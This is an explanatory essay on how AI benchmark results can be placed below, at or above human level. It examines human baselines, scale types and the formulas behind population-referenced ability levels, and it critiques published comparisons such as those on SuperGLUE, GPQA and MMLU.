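# Reporting AI capabilities as below, at or above human level on a common population-referenced scale

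## Why a benchmark score does not show how a system compares with people

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run different systems on the same set and use the scores to compare them or to follow progress from one model to the next. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies of benchmarking, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove cut into a surface to support a levelling rod. The groove gave surveyors a known point from which to measure heights.

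Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Educational testers prefer this word because many test questions are phrased as statements. An item in an AI benchmark usually pairs an input with the output that the designers count as correct. A metric then combines the results into a single number, most often the percentage of items that the system got right. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a fundamental part in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Companies and newspapers also use benchmark scores to announce that a system has reached or passed "human level".

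A percentage score gives every item the same weight, whether it is easy or hard and whether it requires memory, reasoning or sustained attention to a long text. The benchmark MMLU, for example, covers academic subjects from chemistry to law, so two models that both score 90% on it may miss entirely different questions. Scores on different benchmarks are even harder to compare. If a model scores 80% on one and 40% on another, the percentages don't show whether the second has harder items or tests an ability that the model lacks. They also don't show how much blind guessing would earn, which is about 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on questions that require a written answer.

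### An invented example

Suppose a model takes two 100-item benchmarks, Everyday and Chemistry. In Everyday, half the items require reading a bus timetable and the other half require identifying a character's mistaken belief in a short story. Chemistry consists of four-option questions from university exams. A random sample of adults from one city and a group of chemistry graduates take the same two benchmarks.

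| Benchmark | Model | City adults | Chemistry graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| Chemistry | 40% | 28% | 70% |

The model trails both the city adults and the graduates on the test where it scores higher. On the chemistry test, where it scores 40%, it is ahead of the city adults, who do little better than guess, and far behind the graduates. One newspaper could therefore report the 40% as "above human" and another as "below human", and both would be correct for the group they used as the comparison.

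The choice of items matters as much as the choice of people. Suppose the model gets 98% of the timetable items and 62% of the story items, while the city adults get 84% and 96%. With 50 items of each kind, the averages are the 80% and 90% in the table. With 80 timetable items and 20 story items, the model would score about 91% and the adults about 86%, so the model would rank above the adults on Everyday instead of below them, though neither the model nor the people had changed. The two scores are equal at about 71 timetable items in 100. The idea of an "everyday" test does not determine whether 50 or 80 is the right number.

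Published comparisons of AI with people give conflicting results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, leading models score 85 to 88%, while experts in the field score about 70%. A 2025 evaluation of AI agents found that the best systems reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Early tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, suggested that language models did almost as well as people, but follow-up work found the ability brittle. The model scores are now dated, but the conflict does not depend on the year, because each comparison uses its own test items and its own group of people.

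### Baselines, populations and two kinds of reference

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark. A fair comparison requires people and systems to work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems on a range of cognitive abilities, lists these conditions as the instructions, examples, response format and access to outside tools.

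Many benchmarks have no human baseline. According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), a surprising number of evaluations claim to measure human-like performance without any human data. The paper also gives reason to doubt that an answer key can stand in for that data. Its researchers gave items from common benchmarks to human participants and found high levels of disagreement with the official answers. For one item, participants rated how strongly a statement supported a conclusion on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average was 69.4, or moderately supportive, but the benchmark's official answer was "unsupportive". A model that agreed with the participants would be marked wrong. A perfect score is therefore no substitute for a human baseline on tasks like this, where the key records a designer's judgement.

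Even when a benchmark includes a human baseline, readers still need to know who was tested. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging the quality of benchmarks, gives the full 15 points for reporting human performance only if a benchmark states the figure and explains how it was obtained, including whether the group was average or expert. A benchmark gets 10 points for stating only the figure and 5 for mentioning human performance in passing. Reviews of published baselines have found that many are based on small groups of people chosen because they were easy to recruit.

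The people who take the test are a sample meant to represent a larger group, the reference population. We may learn a good deal about graduate students by testing forty of them, but very little about adults in general. Psychologists call the usual bias W.E.I.R.D. because so many of their participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

Even with perfect sampling, someone has to choose the population, and that choice changes how well a system must perform to reach human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the grounds that real work draws on abilities that mature in adulthood and improve with schooling. Romero and colleagues prefer everyone alive. They concede that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI system may reach "human level" more easily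 than it would against educated, healthy adults. Either choice is defensible, but a claim that doesn't state its population isn't, because nobody can check it.

A tester who has a reference population can build a norm-referenced scale, whose values depend on how that population performs. For example, a child with a percentile rank of 84 scored higher than 84% of the reference group. The levels of a criterion-referenced scale instead describe what a task requires or what a person can do. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the candidate has to park the car regardless of how other candidates perform. The National Academies Press' *Glossary* of testing terms likewise distinguishes between comparing a test taker with other people and estimating how much of a defined body of content the test taker has learned.

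A percentile rank shows where someone stands among others but does not show what they can do, and it shifts when the reference group changes. A criterion-referenced level shows what someone can do and does not depend on a reference group, but levels on different scales have no common unit. For example, Romero and colleagues note that a tester could measure short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers a person can remember, but nobody can say how many remembered numbers equal one level of metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They propose tying both scales to an outside reference, the share of people who succeed, much as James Watt's horsepower gave later engineers one unit for the power that a mill needs and the power that a light bulb needs.

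### What the numbers on a scale permit

Results are commensurate when their units allow comparison across benchmarks or abilities. The idea appears in Euclid's geometry, where two lengths have a common measure when both are whole multiples of a third length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. The type of scale determines how much a comparison can establish, and the standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens.

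An ordinal scale gives only order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and a mineral at 4 is harder than one at 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 9 to 10. An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the thermometer, but an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because 0 °C is not the lowest possible temperature. Kelvin is a ratio scale, which means it starts from a true zero, and on it the hotter object is only about a tenth hotter. Metres, kilograms and seconds are also ratio scales, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank.

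As a count of correct answers, a benchmark percentage is a ratio scale, since 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40, but as a measure of ability it is a much weaker scale. Stevens's 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with mineral hardness and street numbers. A model may need only slightly more of some ability to go from 40% to 50%, while going from 85% to 95% may require solving items that almost nobody can solve. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, though he did not want to ban them, since psychologists often got useful results from them. The warning applies even more strongly to an average over several benchmarks, because percentages from different benchmarks do not even share an order. In the invented example,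 80% on Everyday was a weaker result against either group of people than 40% on Chemistry was against city adults.

Testers have long used item response theory to get around some of these problems when measuring people. It gives each person an ability and each item a difficulty, and places both on the same scale. The chance that a person answers an item correctly depends on the gap between the two and follows an S-shaped curve, near zero when the item is far too hard and near one when it is far too easy. In the simplest version, with ability θ and difficulty b, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Because each item has its own difficulty, testers can compare people who took different tests, provided that the tests share some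 items or some test-takers. Estimating an item's difficulty requires answers from many people, which most AI benchmarks don't have.

### The proposal and what it has to show

Romero and colleagues want to build human-referenced scales without testing people on every benchmark. They start with the rubrics of an existing scheme, ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), which a language model uses to rate how much each item demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. These ratings are criterion-referenced, meaning they depend on the text of the item regardless of who answers it. To add norms, the researchers use items from school and reasoning tests that people have already taken. They give a language model the tested group's results and a description of the group, and the model estimates each item's world success rate, the share of the world population that would answer it correctly under exam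 conditions. Finally, they match the demand levels to the estimated rates, so that each level of each ability corresponds to a share of the world population.

If this works, a new benchmark would need only the rubric ratings. An AI system's results on it would yield a level for each ability, and "below-human", "human-level" and "above-human" would describe where that level lies relative to a specified share of a specified reference population. The researchers present their paper as a first step towards such a programme and a test of its feasibility. Other groups have proposed scales with different units and reference populations, but any such standard raises three questions.

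The scale could cover benchmarks that have no human data only if two substitutions work. First, a rubric rating has to predict how hard people would find an item that none of them has tried. Second, a language model's estimate has to be close to the success rate of populations that nobody has tested. Either substitution could fail even if the other works.

The second question is what a standard would require in practice, such as how much human testing it would still need and which population everyone should use. It would also need evidence that a level means as much for one ability as for another. Romero and colleagues describe their levels as ratio scales, the most demanding of Stevens's types, so that claim needs separate evidence for each ability.

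The third question is whether results would stay comparable over time. Once the leading AI systems come close to full marks on a benchmark, developers turn to a harder one, and the human baseline from the old benchmark does not carry over. Another National Academies Press *Glossary* defines a "common measure" in educational testing as a scale that supports the same conclusions from one place to another and from one year to the next. To meet that definition, a scale for AI has to remain comparable when its items are replaced and when the population it refers to changes. As schooling spreads and populations age, a level that one person in ten reaches today may be more or less common a decade from now.

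## What reviews of published human baselines have found

A scale that places AI systems relative to people needs some results from people, even if a language model estimates the rest. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature on measurement, including how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people, to recommend ways to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT.

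Most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. According to the lay summary of *Position*, many studies tested too few people or gave people and AI systems different tasks. Testing more people reduces the noise in a baseline from a small sample, but it does not make the comparison valid if the tasks differ.

### How the SuperGLUE baselines came about

An earlier review, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), examines such faults in a single benchmark, SuperGLUE, which consists of ten language-understanding tasks. At the time, the best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten. Those systems are long out of date, but how the human scores were obtained still matters.

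On almost every task, people answered a small part of the test set, while the systems answered all of it. For BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test. They scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead could come from the choice of questions alone.

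The scoring also differed from task to task. In WiC, people decided whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and the researchers averaged their individual scores to get 80%. In RTE, people decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the researchers scored the majority answer of five people on each item to get 93.6%. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time, so the two baselines are compatible with people being equally good at both tasks. Real people tend to get the same items wrong, so voting usually helps less than this, but some of the gap probably comes from the scoring method. The best system scored 77.7% on WiC, which is below the human baseline, and 96.0% on RTE, which is above it.

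Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and is unknown for some tasks. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some human scores, including those on MultiRC, a reading test with an undeclared pay rate, where people got 18.2% of the true-or-false judgements wrong. They did not compare different rates on the same task, and they found another possible explanation in the MultiRC answer key. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who gave the same answer to both lost a mark.

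Recruitment can shift a baseline just as much. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), three groups judged whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Among native English speakers hired online, self-described experts in English averaged 68.5% and the others averaged 69.0%. Local students with training in the subject, who spoke English as a second language, averaged 80.8%. The study set out to test whether the best language model beats "mean human accuracy", which first required choosing one of these means.

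Nobody appears to have counted how many AI benchmarks have no human data. All 115 cases in Wei and colleagues' review have a human baseline, so they can't show what share of benchmarks lacks one. Declerck and colleagues also reviewed only benchmarks that report human performance, but they noted that most tasks on Dynabench, a platform where people write questions meant to make current models fail, reported no human performance.

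### What STREAM asks developers to report

Some of these faults would be easier to spot if developers reported baselines in a standard way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed such a standard for the reports that AI companies publish alongside new models. The standard covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Human baselines are useful for these benchmarks because evaluators often treat expert-level performance as a warning sign and lower performance as reassurance.

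McCaslin and colleagues revised their draft standard after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, five of which concern baselines. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting the whole criterion.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
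| Who took the test | Number of people and their qualifications, including field and experience for experts | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| How they scored | Suitable summary statistics | Margins of error, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Test conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during testing |
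| Why there is no human baseline | A brief reason, such as cost, law or lack of useful information | Details that support the reason |
| What replaces the baseline | Another way to interpret the score, such as a threshold set by experts | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The first three rows apply to a benchmark with a human baseline and the last two to a benchmark without one. The company's own report has to include all the information, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains it.

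McCaslin and colleagues cite the review by Wei and colleagues for much of this, including the advice that testers calculate beforehand how many participants they need and watch for tests that were shortened for people to save money. They also list incentives, because people who have too little time or no reason to try will score low, and a low baseline makes an AI system look stronger than it is. This benefits the developer on an ordinary benchmark but overstates the risk on a test of dangerous knowledge.

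*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two of the researchers scored the report independently before all three settled disagreements. Each report used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on how to fix problems in laboratory work. The o3 and Claude reports gave human scores for it. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models, which showed some improvement but did not show how worrying the results were. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests in that report. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

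The added comparison was also flawed, as Reed and colleagues disclose. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's results suggest how much this difference can matter. Its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer. When the test's makers required every correct answer, on a slightly different set of questions, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Because one score fell by 24 points and the other by 15, subtracting a fixed number of points can't convert a score from one version to the other, and these figures don't show what the experts would have scored on the easier version.

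### Conflicting baselines for GPQA and MMLU

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human baselines to anchor an index of AI capability, lists two published expert scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. It takes the higher score, 81.2%, from the paper that introduced GPQA, whose experts held or were studying for doctorates in the field of the question. The lower score, 69.7%, comes from experts whom OpenAI recruited. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which presents the o1 model, describes them as experts with PhDs and reports that o1 surpassed them. The two scores correspond to about 161 and 138 correct answers, so a model that answered 150 questions correctly would be rated above human level against OpenAI's baseline but below it against the GPQA paper's.

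OpenAI's experts had completed their doctorates and still scored lower than a group that included students. This is likely because of how the questions were chosen. Vals AI, a company that tests models, describes the Diamond set as questions that expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts got right. This can't be the full rule, since the validators would then have scored 100%. But if the designers kept questions partly because their own experts had answered them correctly, those experts' score overestimates how other experts would do. OpenAI's group had no part in choosing the questions, so it didn't have this advantage. Differences in effort, time or field could also have contributed, and the two percentages aren't enough to separate these causes.

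The same selection pulls the non-expert score down. The Policy Lab lists 21.9% for people with or working towards a doctorate in another field, apparently worse than the 25% expected from blind guessing on four-option questions. That score reflects how the test was built as much as the people who took it. If at most one of three non-experts may answer any question correctly, their combined score can't exceed 33%, however much they know. Three people who guessed at random on every question would average only about 17% on the questions that survived the rule.

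The gap is even wider on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 34.5% for people without special training, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 89.8% it reports for experts is an estimate, since no group of experts took the test. Many MMLU questions come from practice material for real exams, so the researchers used the 95th-percentile score on each exam where they could find it, such as about 87% on the United States medical licensing exam. Where they couldn't, they made what they call an educated guess.

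The 34.5% is therefore an average for one group of crowd workers across all subjects, while the 89.8% combines the top candidates in medicine with the top candidates in law and every other field. There may be no single person who could reach it. GPT-3, the strongest model of its family in 2020, scored 43.9%, which was already above the crowd workers' average, although Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably presented it as far below expert level.

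### Whether comparison with people is itself the mistake

Some critics would object even to a well-run baseline. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that AI systems are becoming more human-like, and that the people promoting this belief profit from it. Part of their case concerns validity, or whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. They cite a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half gave a contested definition of the ability being tested or none at all, and that slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that the test measured it. If a "reasoning" benchmark doesn't measure reasoning, matching people's scores on it doesn't show human-level reasoning.

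Declerck and colleagues describe cases in which this happened. Some datasets test whether a system can tell if a second sentence follows from a premise. On several of them, systems did surprisingly well without seeing the premise. Crowd workers had often written the false sentences by adding a negative word, and the systems learned to associate such words with false sentences. In another case, a model called BART correctly answered 76% of factual questions that had appeared in its training data, but under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. A person with the same overall score would probably have reached it differently.

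The Policy Lab points out that a person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space. AI models often solve the chemistry problem but fail the common-sense question. An employer can infer a lot about a person from an exam result because the employer knows which abilities tend to go together in people. The same result is much less informative about an AI system.

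Defenders of human baselines attribute the problems to baselines that were done poorly. Wei and colleagues consider baselines vital for interpreting AI evaluations and want researchers to run them better. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if models are compared only with each other, each new one may look only slightly better than the last, even after all of them have passed the level that ought to cause alarm. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes a "human-level" system, which matches people's accuracy, from a "human-like" one, which also shares their patterns of error and uncertainty. Comparing a system with people therefore doesn't always mean saying that the system is like them. For example, a system can solve mathematical problems as accurately as people by methods that no person uses.

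This defence works for claims about accuracy. "The model answered more of these 198 questions than this group of scientists did" is meaningful, and testing the scientists better makes it more reliable. The defence does not support the claim that the model reasons as the scientists do or could do their jobs, because even a flawless baseline would not stop a system from spotting negative words or recalling answers from its training data. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it cautioned that its GPQA result did not imply that o1 was more capable than a PhD holder.

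### What a checklist can repair

A checklist is most useful for preventing omissions. It would have required a benchmark's makers to report that people answered 100 questions while the system answered more than 3,000, or that experts and models took different versions of a test. Declerck and colleagues also ask researchers to publish each person's answers, which would be more useful than any description. Anyone could then rescore RTE by averaging individual scores, as in WiC, and see how much of the difference came from voting.

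A fully reported baseline can still be imprecise if its sample is small. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with a hypothetical baseline of 15 experts who average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Models scoring 55% and 70% would both fall inside that interval. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it would take about 60 experts. Each expert in the example earns $200 an hour for up to eight hours, so the maximum basic pay for a single benchmark would rise from $24,000 to $96,000.

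Some baselines state clearly who took the test but provide very little information about human performance. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the Policy Lab lists 40% for one computer science doctoral student and 90% for one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither score shows how doctoral students or medallists perform as a group. STREAM would not prevent this problem because it covers only how evaluations are reported. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a seriously flawed evaluation can satisfy it.

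A checklist for human baselines also doesn't test whether a benchmark's official answers are right. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* documents its human study well. The study paid 117 people $15 an hour, drew 30 items at random from each of nine benchmarks and recorded answers on a sliding scale. On the benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, people agreed with the official answers only 45% of the time, so random guessing, which would score 50%, would rate as above human level.

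Even flawless studies of separate benchmarks would not produce comparable results. Suppose that the 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, from people with doctorates in other fields, and the 34.5% on MMLU, from crowd workers, both came from large, careful and fully reported studies. We would still not know how either group would do on the other benchmark. If a model beat each group by ten points, the two margins would have no common unit. To compare them, researchers would have to give both benchmarks to the same people, or find a way to convert each result into the score that one common population would have earned.

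## How a population-referenced level is defined and calculated

Even if researchers knew the world success rate of every item, they would need a rule for converting it into a level. Under all the existing rules, each step up the scale divides the share of people who succeed by a fixed number, the base B. If B is 10 and one person in ten can answer the items at one level, one in a hundred can answer the items at the next. The rules differ in where they start counting, and with B = 10 this can change a claim about an AI system by a factor of ten.

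### Four rules for one scale

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ADeLe scheme, whose rubrics rate each demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). The researchers began with the knowledge scales, on which levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle-school, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. They judged that about one person in 10^(L−1) could answer a question at level L, based on statistics on how many people reach each stage and on how students specialise as they advance. By this formula, everyone can answer a level-1 question, one person in ten a level-2 question and one in a thousand a level-4 question. The level-4 figure is far below the share of people who have been to university because graduates usually can't answer undergraduate questions in distant subjects, such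 as chemistry for a history graduate. The researchers extended the pattern to their other scales as a rule of thumb.

Zhou and colleagues also give a general rule based on random samples of 10^L people. An item's level should be the lowest L for which at least 95% of such samples include someone who answers it correctly. They write "highest" instead of "lowest", but a larger sample always has a better chance of including someone who succeeds, so an item that passes at one level also passes at every higher one.

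This rule implies a minimum success rate for each level. If a share p of the population succeeds, a random person fails with probability 1 − p, and all n people in a sample fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The rule requires this probability to be at most 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Since n = 10^L at level L, the minimum success rate is about 3/10^L, or 0.3% at level 3. The approximation is less accurate for small samples. At level 1 the exact minimum is 26% instead of 30%, and at level 0, where each sample is a single person, it is 95%.

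Since L is the lowest level that passes, each level covers a band of success rates. Level 3 covers rates from 0.3% to just under 3%, and the first rule's 1% is near the middle of that band on a logarithmic scale. The two rules therefore agree as long as levels are whole numbers.

Romero and colleagues use formulas because they also need fractional levels. They first summarise the ADeLe scale as p = √B · B^(−L), or equivalently L = log_B(√B/p). With B = 10, the factor √10 is about 3.16, close to the 3 in the sampling rule, and a level-3 item has a success rate of 0.32%. Later in the same passage they adopt L = −log_B(p), under which a level-3 item has a success rate of 0.1%. They also describe levels from 0 up to 1 as covering success rates from 100% down to 10%, and levels from 1 up to 2 as covering 10% down to 1%. Those bands fit only the second formula. Under the first, an item everyone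 can answer is at level 0.5, and an item at level 0 would need a success rate of 316%. Romero and colleagues nevertheless use the first formula again when they compare rubric ratings with estimated success rates.

Zhou and colleagues also depart from their sampling rule when they discuss guessing. They place a ten-option question at level 1 because one person in ten would guess correctly, which matches L = −log_10(p). Under the sampling rule, the question belongs at level 2, because a sample of ten people would include a correct answer only 65% of the time.

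The table shows the results for B = 10.

| Rule | Success rate at level 3 | Level of an item that 3% answer | Level of an item that 50% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 10^(L−1) | 1% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 95% of samples of 10^L people | 0.3% to 3% | 2 | 1 |
| L = log_B(√B/p) | 0.32% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| L = −log_B(p) | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The three rules that allow fractions differ by a constant, half a level from one to the next. This constant changes the result when someone converts a level back into a number of people. It doesn't affect comparisons between items under the same formula, or estimates of B, which depend on how steeply the success rate falls and not on where the scale starts.

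### From the level of an item to the ability of a system

An AI system's ability level is calculated from its results on items with known demand levels. To measure knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand is rated higher than this one, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They group these items by level, work out the share the system answers correctly in each group, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The ability level is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

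The filter left about 3,800 of 16,108 items for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability level was 4.3. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level-5 item, the percentage would have dropped below 40%. The ability level has the advantage that it would have stayed at 4.3, because the model would still have answered the same share of level-5 items correctly.

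The share of people who can answer an item at level 4.3 depends on the formula. With L = −log_10(p), it is one in 20,000, or about 400,000 people worldwide. With the √B formula, it is one in 6,300, or about 1.3 million. With the education-based rule, it is one in 2,000, or about 4 million.

Even with a single agreed formula, the share of people who answer an item correctly does not show how many people are as able as the system. For example, each item in a set could have a world success rate of 50% because half of all people always answer such items correctly and the other half never do, or because everyone gets half of them right. A system that gets half of the items right would perform like everyone in the second case, but in the first it would do better than half of people and worse than the other half.

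The ambiguity matters more for harder items. Suppose the world success rate is 1% and a system answers half of the items correctly. If the same 1% of people always succeed and everyone else always fails, the system is behind that 1% and ahead of the other 99%. If everyone succeeds on one item in a hundred, the system is far ahead of every person alive. Real populations lie somewhere in between. Suppose, for instance, that abilities follow a bell curve and that a person's luck varies as much from item to item as ability varies between people. A person would then need an ability 3.3 standard deviations above the average to get half of these items right, and only about one person in 2,000 has that. Treating the 1% success rate as the share of people who do at least as well as the system would therefore overstate that share by a factor of twenty.

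Zhou and colleagues, in the glossary to the *Nature* version of their paper, define ability the same way for people and AI systems, as the demand level at which the chance of success is one half. To place people on that scale, researchers need to know how the same person does on many items. Romero and colleagues use five sources of human data, but they describe only one, a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, as providing each participant's responses to the items. A success rate for each item is enough to set that item's level, but not to calculate what share of people reach it.

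### How little room there is below the median

In the simplest case, people succeed on every item up to their own level and fail on every item above it. The median person is then at level −log_10(0.5), or about 0.3. Everyone below the median falls between 0 and 0.3, while the top tenth of the population spreads from level 1 to almost level 10.

A log-odds scale would divide the space more evenly. The odds against success are (1 − p)/p, and their logarithm is zero when half of people succeed, positive for harder items and negative for easier ones.

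| World success rate | −log_10(p) | Log-odds against success, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004 | −2.00 |
| 90% | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 75% | 0.12 | −0.48 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Equal steps in L change the success rate by equal factors. They change the odds of success by nearly equal factors only when success is rare, which Romero and colleagues overlook when they write that equal steps in L mean equal multiplicative changes in the odds. With B = 10, a step up from an item with a 1% success rate leads to one with a 0.1% success rate, and the odds shrink by a factor of 10.1. A step up from a 90% item leads to a 9% item, and the odds shrink by a factor of 91.

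Whole-number ratings make the crowding worse. If a rater calculated −log_10(p) exactly and then rounded it, every item that more than 32% of people can answer would be level 0. Under the sampling rule, items with success rates from 26% to 95% are all level 1. So failing an item that nearly everyone can answer would look much like failing one that a third of people can answer.

Ability near the human median is also hard to estimate with this method. Zhou and colleagues note that level 0 normally has no items left after filtering, since an item almost always demands more of some other ability. For Llama's knowledge of natural sciences, level 1 had none either. The estimate for a system near the median would therefore depend on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data. Even a small error there spans a large share of the population. An estimate of 0.3, plus or minus 0.2, ranges from an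 item that 79% of people answer to one that 32% answer.

The log-odds scale has its own drawbacks. It has no lowest value, so an item that everyone can answer is at minus infinity, and it takes a large sample to distinguish an item that 99% of people can answer from one that 99.9% can. But success rates that high may not occur when the reference population is everyone alive. If infants and people with severe illness made up a tenth of the population and could not take a written test, no item on it would have a success rate above 90%.

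### Guessing and the size of the human population

Guessing limits the level a multiple-choice item can reach. With four options, blind guessing gives a success rate of about 25%, so even a very obscure question can't have a level above −log_10(0.25), or 0.6 (1.1 under the √B formula). A tempting wrong option can push the success rate below 25%, but then the rate reflects that option's appeal as well as people's knowledge.

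Guessing also compresses the scale long before that limit. Suppose that 10% of people know the answer to one item and 1% know the answer to another, and that everyone else guesses among four options. The observed success rates are then 32.5% and 25.75%, which give levels of 0.49 and 0.59. A tenfold drop in the share of people who know the answer should raise the level by 1, but here it raises it by only 0.1. Estimating the base from these two items would give about 1.3 instead of 10.

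Testers can subtract the correct answers expected from guessing. If p is the observed rate on a four-option question, the share of people who know the answer is about (p − 0.25)/0.75. The city adults in the invented example, who scored 28% on a four-option chemistry test, would know the answers to about 4% of the questions. An item with that rate is at level 1.4. If the observed rate had been 26%, the corrected rate would be 1.3% and the level 1.9, so an error of two percentage points changes the result by half a level. An item that one person in 750 can answer would have an observed rate of 25.1%. Testers would need about 750,000 people to reliably distinguish that rate from guessing.

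Zhou and colleagues rate guessing separately, on an "unguessability" scale from 0 to 100 that gives the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 for a four-option item. They use this rating to help predict an AI system's results. But the curve they fit to find the ability level can fall to zero, while a system guessing among four options would level off at 25% correct. The level formulas in Romero and colleagues have no term for guessing, although their items from ICAR and from UK Biobank, a large British health study, are all multiple-choice.

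An open-ended item avoids the problem, but the number of people alive still limits the highest level that can have a human reference. With about 8 billion people alive, an item that exactly one of them can answer has a success rate of 1 in 8 billion, which is level 9.9 for B = 10. Harder items have no human reference, and under the sampling rule, level 10 would require samples of 10 billion people. With other bases, the limit is about level 14 for B = 5 and level 7.6 for B = 20.

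The practical ceiling is much lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the battery could include items at level 7 or 8 to test more powerful systems. Under L = −log_10(p), about 800 people in the world could answer a level-7 item and about 80 a level-8 item, too few to find by random sampling. Most studies are too small to measure even level 5, where one person in 100,000 succeeds. The reasoning test in UK Biobank had 168,415 participants in its first round, and a random sample of that size would contain on average fewer than two people who could answer a level-5 item. The share of humanity stated for the upper levels therefore has to be extrapolated from lower levels or estimated by a language model.

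### Whether the levels form a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues want ratio scales, on which an item at level 6 has twice the demand of one at level 3. Psychologists can usually do without ratio scales, since no person has zero ability and they are interested in differences between people. An AI system can run with any amount of computation, including none, so Zhou and colleagues think it makes more sense to give the scales an absolute zero.

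There is a good case for using L = −log_B(p) as a measure of rarity. Level zero means that everyone succeeds, and changing the base multiplies every level by the same number, like converting lengths from metres to feet. Doubling a level squares the success rate. If 10% of people can answer a level-1 item, 1% can answer a level-2 item, which is also the chance that two people picked at random would both answer the level-1 item. Doubling doesn't have this meaning in the other formulas, because they add a constant that moves the zero to a success rate above 100%.

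However, a question that few people can answer may demand little of the ability being measured. Very few people could name the teacher at a particular village school in 1950, but doing so takes no reasoning. The question would therefore be at level 0 on the logical reasoning rubric but near the top of a scale based on success rate. The zero points of the two scales coincide only when all of an item's difficulty comes from the ability being measured, and the filter for dominant demands can only approximate that condition.

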